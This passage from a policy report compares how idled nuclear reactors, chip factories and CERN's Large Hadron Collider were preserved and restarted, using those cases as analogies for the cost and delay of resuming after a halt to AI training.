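Better lay-up would probably not have saved much at Bruce A. Problems with the fuel channels and steam generators had reduced the plant's performance from the late 1980s, years before it closed. Lay-up can slow further decay but can't undo the wear a machine had when it stopped. A large part of *R* in the formula *h* × *t* + *R*(*t*) may therefore be set on the first day, however much the owner later spends on *h*.

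### Japan's idle reactors

After the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, Japan's power companies stopped their remaining reactors, many for inspections that would normally have taken months. The companies kept most of them ready to restart. In early 2013, 48 of the 50 reactors that still worked were idle, and by the 2014 financial year all 50 were.

Japan's trade ministry estimated that maintaining idled reactors cost nine power companies ¥1.2 trillion a year (The Japan Times, *Idled reactor upkeep bleeding utilities by ¥1.2 trillion*, 2013). The companies' accounts for the 2014 financial year showed a total of about ¥1.4 trillion, including ¥548.6 billion for Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), the owner of Fukushima Daiichi (The Japan Times, *Utilities spent ¥1.4 trillion last year to maintain idled reactors*, 2015).

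*何も生み出さなかった10兆円* (2020), by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, covers a longer period, from the 2011 to the 2019 financial year. The centre opposes nuclear power, but it worked from the companies' own financial filings. It found that they spent ¥15.37 trillion on nuclear power over those years, and attributed ¥10.44 trillion of that to reactors that were producing nothing. The ¥10.44 trillion averages about ¥1.16 trillion a year, close to the ministry's estimate.

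The ministry's figure works out at about ¥25 billion per idle reactor each year, or roughly $250 million at the exchange rate of early 2013. That is several times the estimate for Bruce B. The Japanese figures include depreciation, an accounting charge that spreads the price of a plant over its life. Closing a reactor does not save that money, so the true cost of keeping these reactors ready was lower. The companies also could not quickly cut their staff, and the gap still suggests that keeping a large workforce in place costs much more than careful lay-up with a small one. None of these figures includes the fuel that the companies burned in other power stations to replace the lost electricity.

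The companies also had to pay for new safety equipment to meet stricter rules that Japan introduced in 2013, which included measures against terrorism. By 2023, their past and expected spending on safety work at 15 power stations had passed ¥6.09 trillion, according to Japan Today's *Safety costs at nuclear plants in Japan exceed 6 tril. yen*. Some companies had not yet counted the anti-terrorism measures. On these figures, nine years of upkeep cost more than the upgrades.

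Kyushu Electric's Sendai plant was the first to restart, in August 2015. Dalton (2026) reports in *Japan's Kashiwazaki Kariwa-6 Resumes Commercial Operation After More Than 14 Years Offline* that 15 reactors had restarted by April 2026. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan* lists another 10 that are seeking approval. Together, these 25 reactors are half of the 50 that still worked in 2013.

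A reactor can wait more than a decade for approval even when it has no known serious fault. Hokkaido Electric stopped Tomari Unit 3 for a routine inspection in May 2012, when the reactor was less than three years old. It applied for a safety review in July 2013 and received its permit 12 years later, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum's *日本の原子力発電炉（運転中、建設中、計画中など）* (2026), a table of the country's reactors. The governor of Hokkaido gave his consent in December 2025, but Unit 3 was still idle in August 2026. The two older reactors at Tomari entered the review on the same day as Unit 3 and have still not passed.

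At Tokai 2, which the 2011 earthquake shut down, construction has taken longer than the review. The owner applied in May 2014 and had the main permit by September 2018. It expects to finish the safety work in December 2026, more than eight years after getting the permit.

### The restart at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

In January 2026, TEPCO restarted one of its reactors for the first time since the Fukushima accident. Unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on Japan's west coast, had been idle since March 2012. It passed the new safety review in 2017, but the regulator then banned TEPCO from operating it because of flaws in the plant's protection against terrorism. After the regulator lifted the ban, TEPCO still needed the consent of local communities, which it obtained in December 2025, according to Adnkronos' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Plant Restarts Commercial Operations after 14 Yrs*.

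The faults began just before start-up. Operators start a reactor by withdrawing its control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the nuclear reaction going. During a test withdrawal, an alarm failed to sound, and TEPCO delayed the restart by a day.

TEPCO began withdrawing the reactor's 205 control rods, in batches of 26, on the evening of 21 January. Shortly after midnight, an alarm sounded for one rod, and TEPCO suspended the start-up. The plant's chief, Takeyuki Inagaki, promised to examine the equipment "inside-out", according to the American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO restarts Kashiwazaki Kariwa Unit 6* (2026). Slight changes in the current in one cable had set off the alarm, although the current was still within the safe range. Nuclear Engineering International's *Kashiwazaki Kariwa 6 reboots after delay* reports that TEPCO changed the alarm's setting, and World Nuclear News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa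 6 resumes commercial operation* adds that it also replaced parts.

The reactor restarted on 9 February and sent power to the Tokyo area a week later. In March another alarm indicated that a little electricity was leaking to earth from the generator, so TEPCO postponed commercial operation for a second time. Commercial operation began on 16 April, about 50 days after the original target of 26 February.

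It is hard to say how much the long stop contributed. Two of the three problems concerned alarms, and new plants have faults at start-up too. But 50 days is a small delay after almost 14 years, and TEPCO did not have to rebuild anything large to fix the faults it found.

### Crews without a running reactor

Operators of an idle reactor can lose their experience even if the company keeps them on the payroll. TVA limited this loss at Browns Ferry because it had two running reactors next to the idle one. Each operator's licence covered all three, and some operators had worked there when all three last ran. TVA also trained more people and bought a second simulator. By January 2007 it had 87 licensed operators, and the rules required at least 50.

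TVA still had trouble with staffing. Its managers told the watchdog that they had allowed too little time to qualify new staff and licensed operators, and that many managers had left during the project. They advised future projects to have a fully qualified operating crew about two years before start-up. Paying that crew before the plant has any electricity to sell adds to the cost of a restart. TVA was ahead of schedule and could have restarted the reactor in late 2006, but it delayed the restart to refuel Unit 2 first, so that its operators would not have to start two reactors at once.

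TEPCO had no running reactor of its own for almost 14 years. An operator who joined after March 2012 could have reached mid-career without controlling one of the company's reactors at power. Crews can learn procedures and rehearse emergencies on simulators, and they can get some experience with a running reactor at another company's plant. The faults that TEPCO reported in 2026 were in equipment, so they are not evidence that its crews had lost skill. A few months of normal operation can't show that they had kept it either, because operators need their skill most in rare emergencies.

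An AI developer would be closer to TVA's position if it could still do small training runs during a halt, and closer to TEPCO's if it had to stop all training.

### Decay, new rules and lost consent

The delays had several causes, and physical decay was rarely the longest.

| Reactor | Time idle | Longest cause of delay | Repairs and start-up faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 1 | 22 years | TVA had not decided to restart it (17 years) | 5 years of work, including upgrades to newer standards |
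| Bruce A 1 and 2 | 14–17 years | No agreement to restart them (7–10 years) | 7 years of work, including replacement of parts worn before the stop |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | Almost 14 years | Operating ban and local consent (about 8 years) | About 50 days at start-up |
| Tomari 3 | More than 14 years so far | Review under the new safety rules (12 years) | Not yet known |

For most of the time their reactors sat idle, the North American owners had no plan to restart them. Once they had one, the physical work took longest, but only part of that work was due to decay during the shutdown. Bruce Power was replacing parts that had worn out in use, and TVA was modernising an old plant. The steam generator tubes at Palisades are probably a clearer case of damage from a shutdown.

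In Japan, getting permission took the most time. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 waited about five years to pass the safety review, including some time before the new rules existed, and another eight for the ban to end and for local consent. Start-up faults account for about 1% of its idle time. This figure probably understates the effect of decay, because TEPCO had years to find and repair damage while the reactor was idle for other reasons. But if decay had been the main obstacle, the reactor would probably have needed much more work after it had permission to start. TEPCO also loaded fuel into Unit 7 in 2024, and that reactor had still not restarted a year later.

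If new rules delay a restart, the owner can usually meet them by spending money, although the work may take years, as at Tokai 2. Lost consent can also delay a restart, but regaining it depends on whether other people trust the owner. TEPCO had spent years upgrading its reactor and had passed the technical review, but it lost the right to operate the reactor because of the security flaws the regulator then found.

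Both kinds of delay seem likely after a long halt to AI training. Many supporters of a halt want one partly to give governments time to write safety rules, so a developer would probably face stricter requirements when it resumed. Its chips and checkpoints might be ready long before it had shown that it met the new requirements. TVA's agreed list suggests that settling what a restart will require before most of the work begins could shorten the wait.

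### Which reactors owners choose to keep

These cases may make preservation look better than it is. Owners preserve the reactors that are worth restarting and close the others, so the reactors that return were probably in better condition from the start. Half of the Japanese reactors that still worked in 2013 have not restarted and are not listed as seeking approval. If their owners had tried to restart them all, the average restart would probably have cost more and taken longer.

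Within a single plant, the same bias can work the other way. TVA and Bruce Power each restarted two reactors before the ones described here, which suggests that they left the less attractive candidates until last. TVA's project still met its schedule, so the choice of reactor cannot fully explain how restarts turn out. TVA's restart manager expected Unit 1 to cost less and need fewer hours of work because TVA had already restarted Units 2 and 3, according to Engineering News-Record's *With Lessons Learned on Two Restarts Third Time's a Charm*. The first AI developer to return from a long halt would have no earlier restart to learn from.

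## What happens to a chip factory when it is idled?

Chip makers rarely keep whole plants idle for years, as Japan's power companies did. When demand falls, they usually keep the factory running and start fewer chips, because stopping is expensive and restarting takes weeks or months. A company that expects a long wait tends to sell its equipment or, if the building is new, delay buying any.

### Why a chip factory is hard to stop

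Many chips are made together on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Machines called tools build up the circuits in layers by depositing a film, printing a pattern on it with light, etching away the unwanted parts and polishing the surface. An advanced wafer can go through hundreds of these steps over two or three months, so a busy factory always holds a large stock of half-finished wafers. Some wafers can't wait long between steps, because a freshly cleaned surface begins to oxidise in air.

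The building also has to run continuously. The tools stand in clean rooms, where fans push air through filters day and night. NXP, a Dutch chip maker with two factories in Austin, Texas, keeps its clean rooms within one degree of a set temperature and checks its tools for particles a thousandth as wide as a human hair. Chip factories keep ultra-pure water moving around the clock, partly because bacteria grow in standing water. If power, gas or water fails for even a fraction of a second, NXP's systems pause and its staff have to recheck the equipment and the wafers.

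Tools drift out of calibration too. Settings that made good chips before a stop may make bad ones afterward, because temperatures inside the tool and the residue on its walls have changed. Engineers then have to run test wafers, measure them and adjust the tool. Each NXP factory has just under 1,000 tools, and staff must test every one before production resumes.

NXP normally takes about a week to idle one of its factories safely for planned maintenance and another two weeks to restart it. An owner who expects demand to recover within a month or two therefore has little to gain from switching everything off.

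A training run is easier to interrupt than chip production, because a sudden stop loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. A chip maker can't copy a half-finished wafer, so it has to finish the wafer, store it at a step where it won't degrade, or risk losing it.

### What stays on in a stopped factory

Chip makers have no standard names for the ways of idling a factory, so the table uses the power industry's terms. The return times in the table are approximate.

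| State | Air, water and gases | Tools | Staff | Time to full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced output | All running | Some idle, the rest in use | Most of them | Weeks to months, as new wafers work through the line |
| Warm standby | Clean air, temperature control and water still running | Idle but powered, with regular tests | Maintenance crews and most engineers | Weeks to start, then months to ship at the old rate |
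| Cold standby | Heating and chemical safety systems only | Switched off and sealed | A small crew of caretakers | Many months, if the tools still work |
| Empty building | Heating and ventilation at most | Not yet installed | Few or none | One to several years |

In February 2021, NXP had to go almost straight from full production to the bottom of this range. A winter storm overloaded the Texas power grid, and on 15 February the authorities cut off electricity to NXP's factories, then most of their gas and water. Backup generators kept tanks of chemicals and gases stable and ran the safety systems. NXP switched from natural gas to diesel and had plans to make its own nitrogen. About 20 people stayed at each factory around the clock, some sleeping on cots.

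This kept the site safe but did not prevent damage. In the cold, copper pipes burst inside the units that condition the clean rooms' air. NXP had expected the units to last as long as the factory, so it had no easy way to replace them. Workers cut them out, made holes in the roof and lifted in replacements by crane, with less than 12 inches to spare. Staff returned to the clean rooms on 27 February and were still checking the factories' safety in mid-March.

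Less than two weeks without proper heating caused the damage. This suggests that an owner who leaves a chip factory in cold standby must still pay for indoor climate control, which caretakers would also have maintained in Ontario's cheapest reactor lay-up.

### How long two forced stops lasted

Samsung had to stop its own Austin factory in the same storm, and a month later a fire stopped a Renesas factory at Naka, in Japan. Both companies had strong reason to restart quickly because customers badly needed chips that year. Their experience therefore gives a fair idea of the shortest time a large chip factory needs to recover from a serious interruption.

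| | Samsung, Austin | Renesas, Naka |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Power cut during a winter storm | Fire that began in one tool |
| Production stopped | 16 February 2021 | 19 March 2021 |
| Recovery began | About five or six weeks later | After 29 days, at just under 10% of capacity |
| Full or nearly full output | 90% by 31 March, after 43 days | 100% on 24 June, after 97 days |
| Estimated loss | 300–400 billion won ($270–360 million) | ¥23.9 billion (about $220 million) |

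An official told KED Global that Samsung had suffered no significant damage because the local power company had warned it of the blackout, giving it time to prepare. But Samsung later said that the stop had affected about 71,000 wafers (Kim, 2021, *W400 bil. losses incurred from Austin fab shutdown*). Its estimate of the damage works out at roughly $4,000–5,000 per wafer.

Samsung also sent about 300 employees to help, and the plant resumed normal operations after a six-week shutdown, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics' US Austin Plant Resumes Normal Operations After 6-Week Shutdown*. The chairman of VLSI Research, a market research firm, had predicted that the recovery would take several months, according to the same newspaper's *Samsung's US Austin Factory Shutdown 'Prolonged'*.

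The fire at Renesas' Naka factory damaged about 5% of the clean room, according to Evertiq, but the whole production line in the building stopped. The fire and its smoke affected 23 tools. According to Renesas' *UPDATE 4* (2021), around three-quarters of the unfinished wafers survived, which helped the company start shipping again sooner.

Renesas had promised to resume production within a month, and did so a day or two early. But according to Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021), capacity on the first day was just under 10% of its level before the fire. The company aimed for 50% by the end of April and 100% by the end of May. It reported reaching only 88% by then, as it was still installing the last replacement tool, a polishing machine that had arrived on 27 May.

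According to Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021), production returned to 100% on the evening of 24 June, but the company did not expect shipments to recover until about the third week of July because the new wafers still had to go through the rest of the line. The fire kept the factory completely idle for one month, but customers were waiting for up to four months after it.

The loss in the table is a forecast for the first half of 2021 from Renesas' *UPDATE 8* (2021). It combines lost business, discarded stock and repair costs, so only part of it is restart cost in the sense used for reactors.

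Naka's restart time could accurately be given as 29 days or four months, depending on what counts as a restart. States that agreed to halt AI training and wanted to know how fast a rival could return would also have to define "return", since the rival might do a first small training run long before its project was back at full scale.

Naka also shows that a chip factory's output can depend on a few machines. Every wafer has to pass through every step, so one missing tool can limit the output of hundreds of working ones. At Palisades, too, much of the restart cost came from one worn-out component. Removing only a few well-chosen tools would be enough to make a chip factory slow to restart.

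Customers, construction firms and toolmakers all helped Renesas recover. It would probably have waited longer for replacement tools if many companies had needed them at once. AI developers could face similar delays at the end of a worldwide halt, when they might all be trying to order chips and electrical equipment in the same few months.

### Why chip makers cut output instead

In 2022 people bought fewer computers and smartphones, which left memory-chip makers with far too many chips. The two main kinds they sell are DRAM, which holds data while a device is working, and NAND, which keeps data when the power is off. The average price of DRAM sold by Micron, the largest American producer, fell by almost half in the company's 2023 financial year, and its NAND price fell by slightly more. Fortune (2022) reports that Micron's chief executive called the gap between supply and demand the worst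 in 13 years.

Micron responded by reducing wafer starts, the number of new wafers that enter production, rather than closing its factories. It first cut them by about 20%, according to TechPowerUp, and by June 2023 the cut was nearly 30%.

Its competitors took similar steps. Kioxia of Japan reduced its wafer starts by about 30% from October 2022. SK Hynix of South Korea said that month that it would more than halve its investment for 2023 and make fewer of its least profitable chips. Samsung, the largest producer, waited until April 2023 to announce a substantial cut, and gave no figure. The delay helped Samsung because its competitors' cuts helped support the price of its chips.

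Cutting wafer starts saves silicon, chemicals and some electricity, but most of a chip factory's costs continue. The owner has already bought the tools and still has to pay the engineers and keep the clean rooms running. Accountants normally add a share of these fixed costs to the value of each chip, and the company records them as an expense when it sells the chip. If the factory makes unusually few chips, the company must instead record the fixed costs of the unused capacity as an expense immediately, which the industry calls an underutilisation charge.

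Micron recorded charges for idle tools of $222 million in the three months to the end of August 2023 and $165 million in the next three. Each was about 15% of its operating loss for the period. Micron lost more from falling prices, which led it to write down the value of its unsold chips by $1.83 billion over the financial year.

The larger charge amounts to almost $900 million a year, for a company that had idled somewhat less than a third of its wafer starts. This figure is an imperfect measure of holding cost. It probably includes a lot of depreciation, which Micron would have had to record even if it had shut down completely. But it leaves out the increase in the cost of each chip Micron still made, since those chips had to carry more of the factory's expenses.

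Micron also moved some of its idle tools to lines that made its newest chips, rather than keeping them all ready for demand to return. Those chips need more processing steps, so the same tools can process fewer wafers. In Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023), the company called the result a "structural reduction" in capacity. It expected wafer starts to stay well below their 2022 level for the foreseeable future and warned that adding capacity again would take a long time. By late 2025, AI data centres were buying so much memory that the industry's oversupply had turned into a shortage.

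This was a sensible use of equipment for Micron, and it shows how spare capacity can disappear during a downturn without anyone deciding to give it up. An AI company that stopped training would have the same reason to put its idle chips to other work, such as answering customers' requests. It could switch them back much more easily, because it would have to change the software and perhaps disappoint some customers, but not move any machines.

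Micron kept up its research through the slump. It spent $845 million on research and development in the three months to the end of November 2023, almost exactly as much as a year earlier, although it was losing more than $1 billion a quarter. Chip makers in trouble cut output of existing products but keep developing the next generation. An AI halt would do roughly the reverse, because companies could keep selling their existing models but could not train better ones. The low cost of a production cut is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a halt in training.

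### What Micron paid to keep Lehi underused

Micron could spread its 2023 cuts across many factories that made products it still wanted. But its factory at Lehi, Utah, depended on a single product, 3D XPoint, a type of memory that Intel sold as Optane. Too few people bought it, which cost Micron about $400 million a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron to Sell 3D XPoint Fab to Texas Instruments for $900 Million*.

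The loss at Lehi was more than the roughly $250 million a year that Japan's power companies spent on each idle reactor, and about ten times the estimated cost of careful lay-up at Bruce B. The comparison is loose, since Lehi was still producing some chips and the loss probably includes depreciation. But it helps explain why owners do not keep unwanted chip factories for long.

In March 2021 Micron announced that it would stop making 3D XPoint and sell the factory, and it completed the sale to Texas Instruments on 22 October (Micron, 2021). Texas Instruments paid $900 million. Micron valued the deal at $1.5 billion because it also kept tools and other assets worth about $600 million, which it planned to sell or move to its other factories (Micron, 2021). At a cost of $400 million a year, waiting for customers would have used up that $1.5 billion in less than four years.

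Texas Instruments wanted a building that could handle large wafers, with a trained workforce, and it offered a job to everyone at the site. It had no use for 3D XPoint. Texas Instruments' *TI to acquire Micron 300-mm semiconductor factory* (2021) presents the purchase as a way to lower costs and gain more control over the supply chain.

SemiAnalysis' *Micron Sells 3D X-Point Lehi, Utah Fab to Texas Instruments For $1.5B* reports that Texas Instruments expected to lose about $75 million a quarter on unused capacity at Lehi during 2022, while it installed its own tools in a fairly empty building. That is $300 million a year, only 25% less than Micron had been losing. The two companies may have counted their costs differently, but removing most of the tools evidently didn't make the factory cheap to hold. The factory still had its staff and clean rooms, and Texas Instruments had just paid $900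 million for it.

Production began in December 2022, about 14 months after the sale. This was quick for a factory that had changed owner, product and much of its equipment. Unlike Holtec at Palisades, Texas Instruments took over a team that already knew the building.

### Buildings that waited for their tools

Intel began building Fab 42 in Chandler, Arizona, in 2011, as part of a planned $5.2 billion investment. President Obama visited in January 2012 and presented it as an example of the future of American manufacturing. Builders finished in late 2013, but personal computer sales were weak by then, and Intel decided not to install the chipmaking tools. The factory had heating and air conditioning but no production equipment, according to bit-tech's *Intel announces plan to bring Arizona's Fab 42 online*.

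The factory had no staff either. The Arizona Republic's *Intel says factory to stay shut for now* (2014) reported that Intel had hired the 1,000 people it promised, but they were working elsewhere on the same campus. A spokesman said that Intel would use the building "for future technologies at a future date".

Intel kept the factory empty for about three years. In February 2017 it announced that it would spend more than $7 billion to complete it (Intel, 2017). The City of Chandler's *Semiconductor Industry Investment Timeline in Chandler* records that the factory became fully operational in 2020, at least three years after the decision to finish it and about nine years after construction began.

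During those years Intel changed its plans for the factory. It had designed the factory for what it called its 14-nanometre process, but in 2017 it planned to use a 7-nanometre process, two generations newer. (Smaller numbers mean newer methods that fit more circuitry on a chip.) The factory eventually opened with the 10-nanometre process, the generation in between. If Intel had installed tools in 2014, they would have been two generations behind its plans by 2017. Because it waited, it could buy equipment for the products it then wanted.

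Part of the building's design became outdated during the wait. Intel had made it suitable for 450-millimetre wafers because it expected the industry to move to that size, according to Tom's Hardware. The industry stayed with 300 millimetres, but the building was still usable because it was larger than the tools for that size needed.

Texas Instruments had done something similar at RFAB, its factory in Richardson, Texas. It broke ground in 2004, then left the finished building empty until late 2009. During that year's recession, it bought tools for $172.5 million from Qimonda, a bankrupt memory maker, and began to move them in. RFAB started shipping chips about a year later. Texas Instruments gained more from waiting than Intel did, because it could buy nearly new equipment cheaply from a bankrupt competitor, and its analogue chips did not need the latest tools.

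Companies still delay factories in this way. In February 2025 Intel postponed the opening of its first new factory in Ohio, originally planned for 2025, to 2030 or 2031. Later that year it said it would slow construction further to match demand. Delay costs less at this stage because most of the equipment has not yet been bought.

Companies do less to preserve older production lines. Renesas plans to end production at its Takasaki factory in Japan within two to three years but to keep its researchers there, according to AutoTechInsight's *Renesas plans to halt production at Takasaki factory*. The company closed another factory, in Kofu, in October 2014 and reopened it in April 2024, after announcing a ¥90 billion investment. It reused the building but installed a new line, because the old ones had used smaller wafers.

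### An empty building and a working line

An owner who leaves a building empty avoids most of the costs described above, because there are no tools to recalibrate, no wafers to save and no production staff to pay. The owner pays mainly for heating, security, taxes and interest on the construction cost. Restarting is very expensive, but most of the money goes to tools the owner would have had to buy anyway. The main disadvantage is time. Fab 42 took at least three years to reach full operation after Intel decided to finish it, while Samsung had a stopped line almost back to normal in six weeks.

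A company that idles a working chip line has already paid for the tools, which lose value every month whether or not they run. If it wants to use them later, it must also keep paying for staff and clean air. Neither Micron nor its competitors idled a whole factory this way in 2022–23, and at Lehi, Micron gave up after a few months of looking at the alternatives. How much is worth spending to keep a factory ready depends on how likely the owner is to need it again, and how soon.

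AI developers have both kinds of facility. A company with a half-built data centre could finish the walls, cooling and grid connection, and wait to buy the AI chips. It would lose little in a three-year halt, and could then install newer chips than it had first planned. If a company already had a hall full of working AI chips, they would become outdated while sitting idle, unless the company found another use for them. A halt would therefore waste much less money if it began before the chips arrived.

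## How are particle accelerators stopped and started again?

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, regularly stops its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) for years at a time and has so far always restarted it. The LHC is much harder to leave idle than an empty factory building because it works only when thousands of magnets are colder than outer space, and preparing them after a long stop can take most of a year.

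The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre underground ring in which two beams of protons travel in opposite directions and collide. It first ran in September 2008. Since then it has had one long accidental stop and three planned ones, the most recent of which began in June 2026.

### Why the LHC takes months to switch on

The ring has 1,232 dipole magnets, which bend the beams, and 392 quadrupoles, which focus them. Their superconducting coils carry huge currents without resistance at very low temperatures. CERN cools most of them with liquid helium to 1.9 kelvin, or about -271°C.

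Engineers have to warm a magnet to room temperature before they can repair its inside. They can warm one of the ring's eight sectors at a time, but according to Lamont, in *What like a beam can undeceive!*, warming a sector and cooling it again takes about ten weeks. Even a one-day repair can therefore put a sector out of use for more than two months.

The electrical tests come next. After the second long shutdown, CERN allowed 16 weeks for each sector: two to check the wiring, one to test the system that protects the magnets, five to power the circuits and eight for magnet training. Apollonio, Bednarek and colleagues report in *Summary of the Post-Long Shutdown 2 LHC Hardware Commissioning Campaign* that the whole programme had about 21,000 tests.

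Magnet training is necessary because a superconducting magnet often can't hold its full current on the first attempt. As operators raise the current, the magnetic forces on the coil grow, and a tiny movement can release enough heat to stop one spot from superconducting. That spot then heats the coil around it, which is called a quench. A protection system detects the quench, spreads the heat through the magnet and drains the current. After the magnet has cooled, the operators try again, and it usually holds a higher current than before.

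The 154 dipoles in a sector share one circuit, so a quench in any of them interrupts the training of the others. Recovery usually takes six to eight hours, which limits each sector to about two training quenches a day. Including the other tests, preparing the magnets can take eight or nine months, according to CERN's *How to train your magnets*.

The last few per cent of performance take a disproportionate share of this time. CERN designed the LHC for beams of 7 TeV (trillion electronvolts, a measure of each proton's energy). Reaching 6.5 TeV in 2015 took 172 quenches, according to Todesco. In 2021–22, CERN trained three sectors to 7 TeV and the other five to 6.8 TeV, which is 5–8% higher than in 2015. This took about three times as many quenches, 504 in total, based on adding up the figures in Apollonio and colleagues.

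It is unclear whether age or idleness makes training harder. CERN had tested every dipole before installing it, but in 2008 some performed worse in the tunnel than expected. Todesco could not establish whether these magnets had been like that from the start or had deteriorated since.

### The accident of September 2008

On 19 September 2008, nine days after the first beams, engineers were testing the last of the LHC's eight sectors at high current when a connection between two magnets failed. Physics World's *LHC repairs under way* reports that the faulty joint caused an electric arc that punctured the helium system. Two tonnes of helium escaped with enough force to tear some magnets from their anchors in the concrete floor, and another four tonnes leaked into the tunnel.

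CERN had to take 53 magnets to the surface. Only one shaft was wide enough for the dipoles, which are 15 metres long, and the vehicles that carried them through the tunnel moved at 2 kilometres an hour. Teams also had to clear flakes of insulation from long stretches of beam pipe.

The repair was easier because CERN had only just finished building the LHC. It still had spare magnets, the station where it had tested the originals, and the staff who had assembled and installed them. CERN's *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008) describes how CERN moved those staff to the repair. An early estimate put the cost of the repair at no more than 15 million Swiss francs, plus 10–20 million to replace the spares, for a machine that had cost about €3 billion. The same accident 15 years later would probably have taken longer to repair, unless CERN had kept the spares and the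 skills.

In December 2008, CERN expected the damaged sector to be ready for powering by the end of June 2009. The whole Large Hadron Collider (LHC) reached its operating temperature on 8 October, and beams circulated again on 20 November, 14 months after the accident, according to CERN's *The LHC is back* (2009).

That restart was only partial. CERN planned to run the beams at 3.5 TeV in 2010, half the design energy, because other connections might also be weak. It did not fix them all until the first long shutdown, more than four years after the accident. As at the Renesas chip factory at Naka, full recovery took far longer than the first restart.

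### The planned shutdowns

The first long shutdown took 23 months of work by about 1,000 people a day, according to CERN Bulletin's *LS1 to LHC Report* (2015). Planning began two years before the shutdown. No commercial software could handle the schedule, so the coordinator split it into many smaller projects and wrote code to combine them.

For the largest job, which was left over from 2008, workers opened and inspected all 1,695 connections between magnets, according to Newsline's *From shutdown to cooldown* (2014). These contained 10,170 high-current joints, and the teams remade about 3,000 of them, according to Lamont's *The LHC in Run 2* (2015). More than 350 people worked on the project, which took about a million working hours including preparation.

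| Shutdown | Beam stopped | Beam returned | Collisions at the new energy | Main work on the LHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | February 2013 | April 2015 | June 2015, at 6.5 TeV per beam | Inspecting and strengthening the connections between magnets |
| Second | December 2018 | April 2022, after a two-week test in October 2021 | July 2022, at 6.8 TeV per beam | Improving electrical insulation and replacing 19 dipoles |
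| Third | June 2026 | Mid-2030, if the plan holds | After mid-2030 | Replacing 1.2 kilometres of the ring to produce more collisions |

In March 2020, during the second shutdown, the pandemic forced CERN to put its machines into a safe state and suspend the work. Activities resumed from May, and a manager quoted in CERN's *LS2 Report* credited the records that teams had made before they left. Even with these records, teams often had to do the work in a different order because many partner institutes were still closed and many contractors could not travel. CERN moved the first test beams back by four months, according to Accelerating News' *New schedule for CERN's accelerators and experiments*.

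The restart in 2021 caused more trouble than the long idle period had. Two sectors developed short circuits of a kind that can occur when metal contracts during cooling, and each took about 11 weeks to repair. Two more faults followed training quenches. A damaged magnet coil took 20 weeks to repair, and a damaged diode, a part that carries current around a quenched magnet, took 18. Apollonio and colleagues report that CERN then studied the risk of further training and settled for 6.8 TeV instead of 7. CERN also had to repeat about 17,000 tests because of repairs and schedule changes.

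During the beam test in October 2021, operators found one more fault when they noticed the beam losing protons at one spot. X-ray images showed a loose metal contact, called an RF finger, in the beam's path. Physics World had warned in 2008 that warming and cooling the ring could damage these contacts. CERN warmed that sector of the ring for the second time in 2021 and finished retesting it on 14 April 2022, eight days before the beams returned.

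Regular tests of a stopped machine can find some faults early, but a full test of the LHC requires cooling and powering the magnets, which can itself break something. AI chips are much less sensitive to being switched off and on. The closer parallel is a large training run after a long halt, which might reveal software and network faults that smaller tests had missed.

### The shutdown that began in 2026

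Operators dumped the LHC's last beams on 27 June 2026. CERN's other particle accelerators, some of which feed the LHC, ran until the end of August. Since 7 September, teams have been removing 28 superconducting magnets from either side of the two largest experiments, according to CERN's *The disconnection of the LHC has begun*. The new focusing magnets will produce fields about 40% stronger, and the first should reach the tunnel at the start of 2029.

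The smaller machines will restart in stages from 2028. CERN announced in August that the LHC will be the last to restart, in mid-2030. In November, TechRadar's *Large Hadron Collider monteras isär för att installera magneter* (2026) still gave the date as June 2030.

At the end of 2020, CERN planned to begin this shutdown at the start of 2025 and finish in mid-2027, according to Accelerating News' *LS2 Report*. In January 2022 it moved the start to 2026 and allowed three years instead of two and a half, as CERN Courier reported. It now plans to stop for about four years and restart three years later than it planned in 2020. Most of the extra time is for building and installing better equipment, so the delay is weak evidence of how fast CERN could restart the old LHC. But it shows that even a well-organised laboratory can miss the end date of a planned stop by years.

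### What CERN still pays for during a shutdown

*Energy activities at CERN* (Sapountzoglou, 2025) reports that CERN used an average of 1,260 gigawatt-hours of energy a year during the LHC's last two operating periods. The LHC uses roughly half of CERN's electricity, and CERN attributes a large share of that to keeping the magnets cold.

CERN still uses a lot of electricity when the beams are stopped. *Energy consumption*, a page on the educational website LHC Closer, puts CERN's demand at about 200 megawatts when the machines are running and 80 in winter, when they are not. At 80 megawatts all year, CERN would use about 700 gigawatt-hours. It may use less in a long shutdown, when many of the magnets are warm.

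The money CERN saves on energy during a shutdown is small compared with its other costs. According to CERN, energy takes 5–10% of the annual budget when the machines are running and less during shutdowns. Most of the rest pays for people, equipment and contracts, and a shutdown still requires a lot of each. CERN expects the current shutdown to involve thousands of specialists from its own staff and partner institutes.

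A long shutdown at CERN is more expensive than cold standby because CERN keeps paying a skilled workforce, but it gets a better machine in return. Japan's power companies also kept most of their workforce after 2011, but for much of that time they had no restart date and no electricity to sell.

Staff who work on a machine while it is off also learn more about it. When the operators took back the LHC in 2015, the head of operations said they were "carrying considerable experience forward". They still had to relearn some things at higher energy, and they had about two months scheduled between the beam's first full circuit and the first collisions at 6.5 TeV.

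### Machines that stopped without a date to return

PEP-II, a ring at the SLAC laboratory in California, collided electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts. SLAC had planned to run it until September 2008, but a cut in federal funding ended the last run in April. The laboratory then kept the ring in a minimal-maintenance state. Most of the equipment stayed in the tunnel, but SLAC had no plan to use it there again.

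A planned Italian machine called SuperB would have reused many of the ring's magnets and other parts, but Italy cancelled it in 2012. SLAC found other uses for the 3-kilometre linear accelerator that had supplied PEP-II with particles. The last third began to drive an X-ray laser in 2009, and SLAC later removed the first third to make room for another laser. It also took apart the detector that had recorded PEP-II's collisions. SLAC could probably have restarted the ring in the first year or two if it had been given the money. After those changes, it would also have needed a new supply of positrons and a new detector, even if the ring itself was still in good condition.

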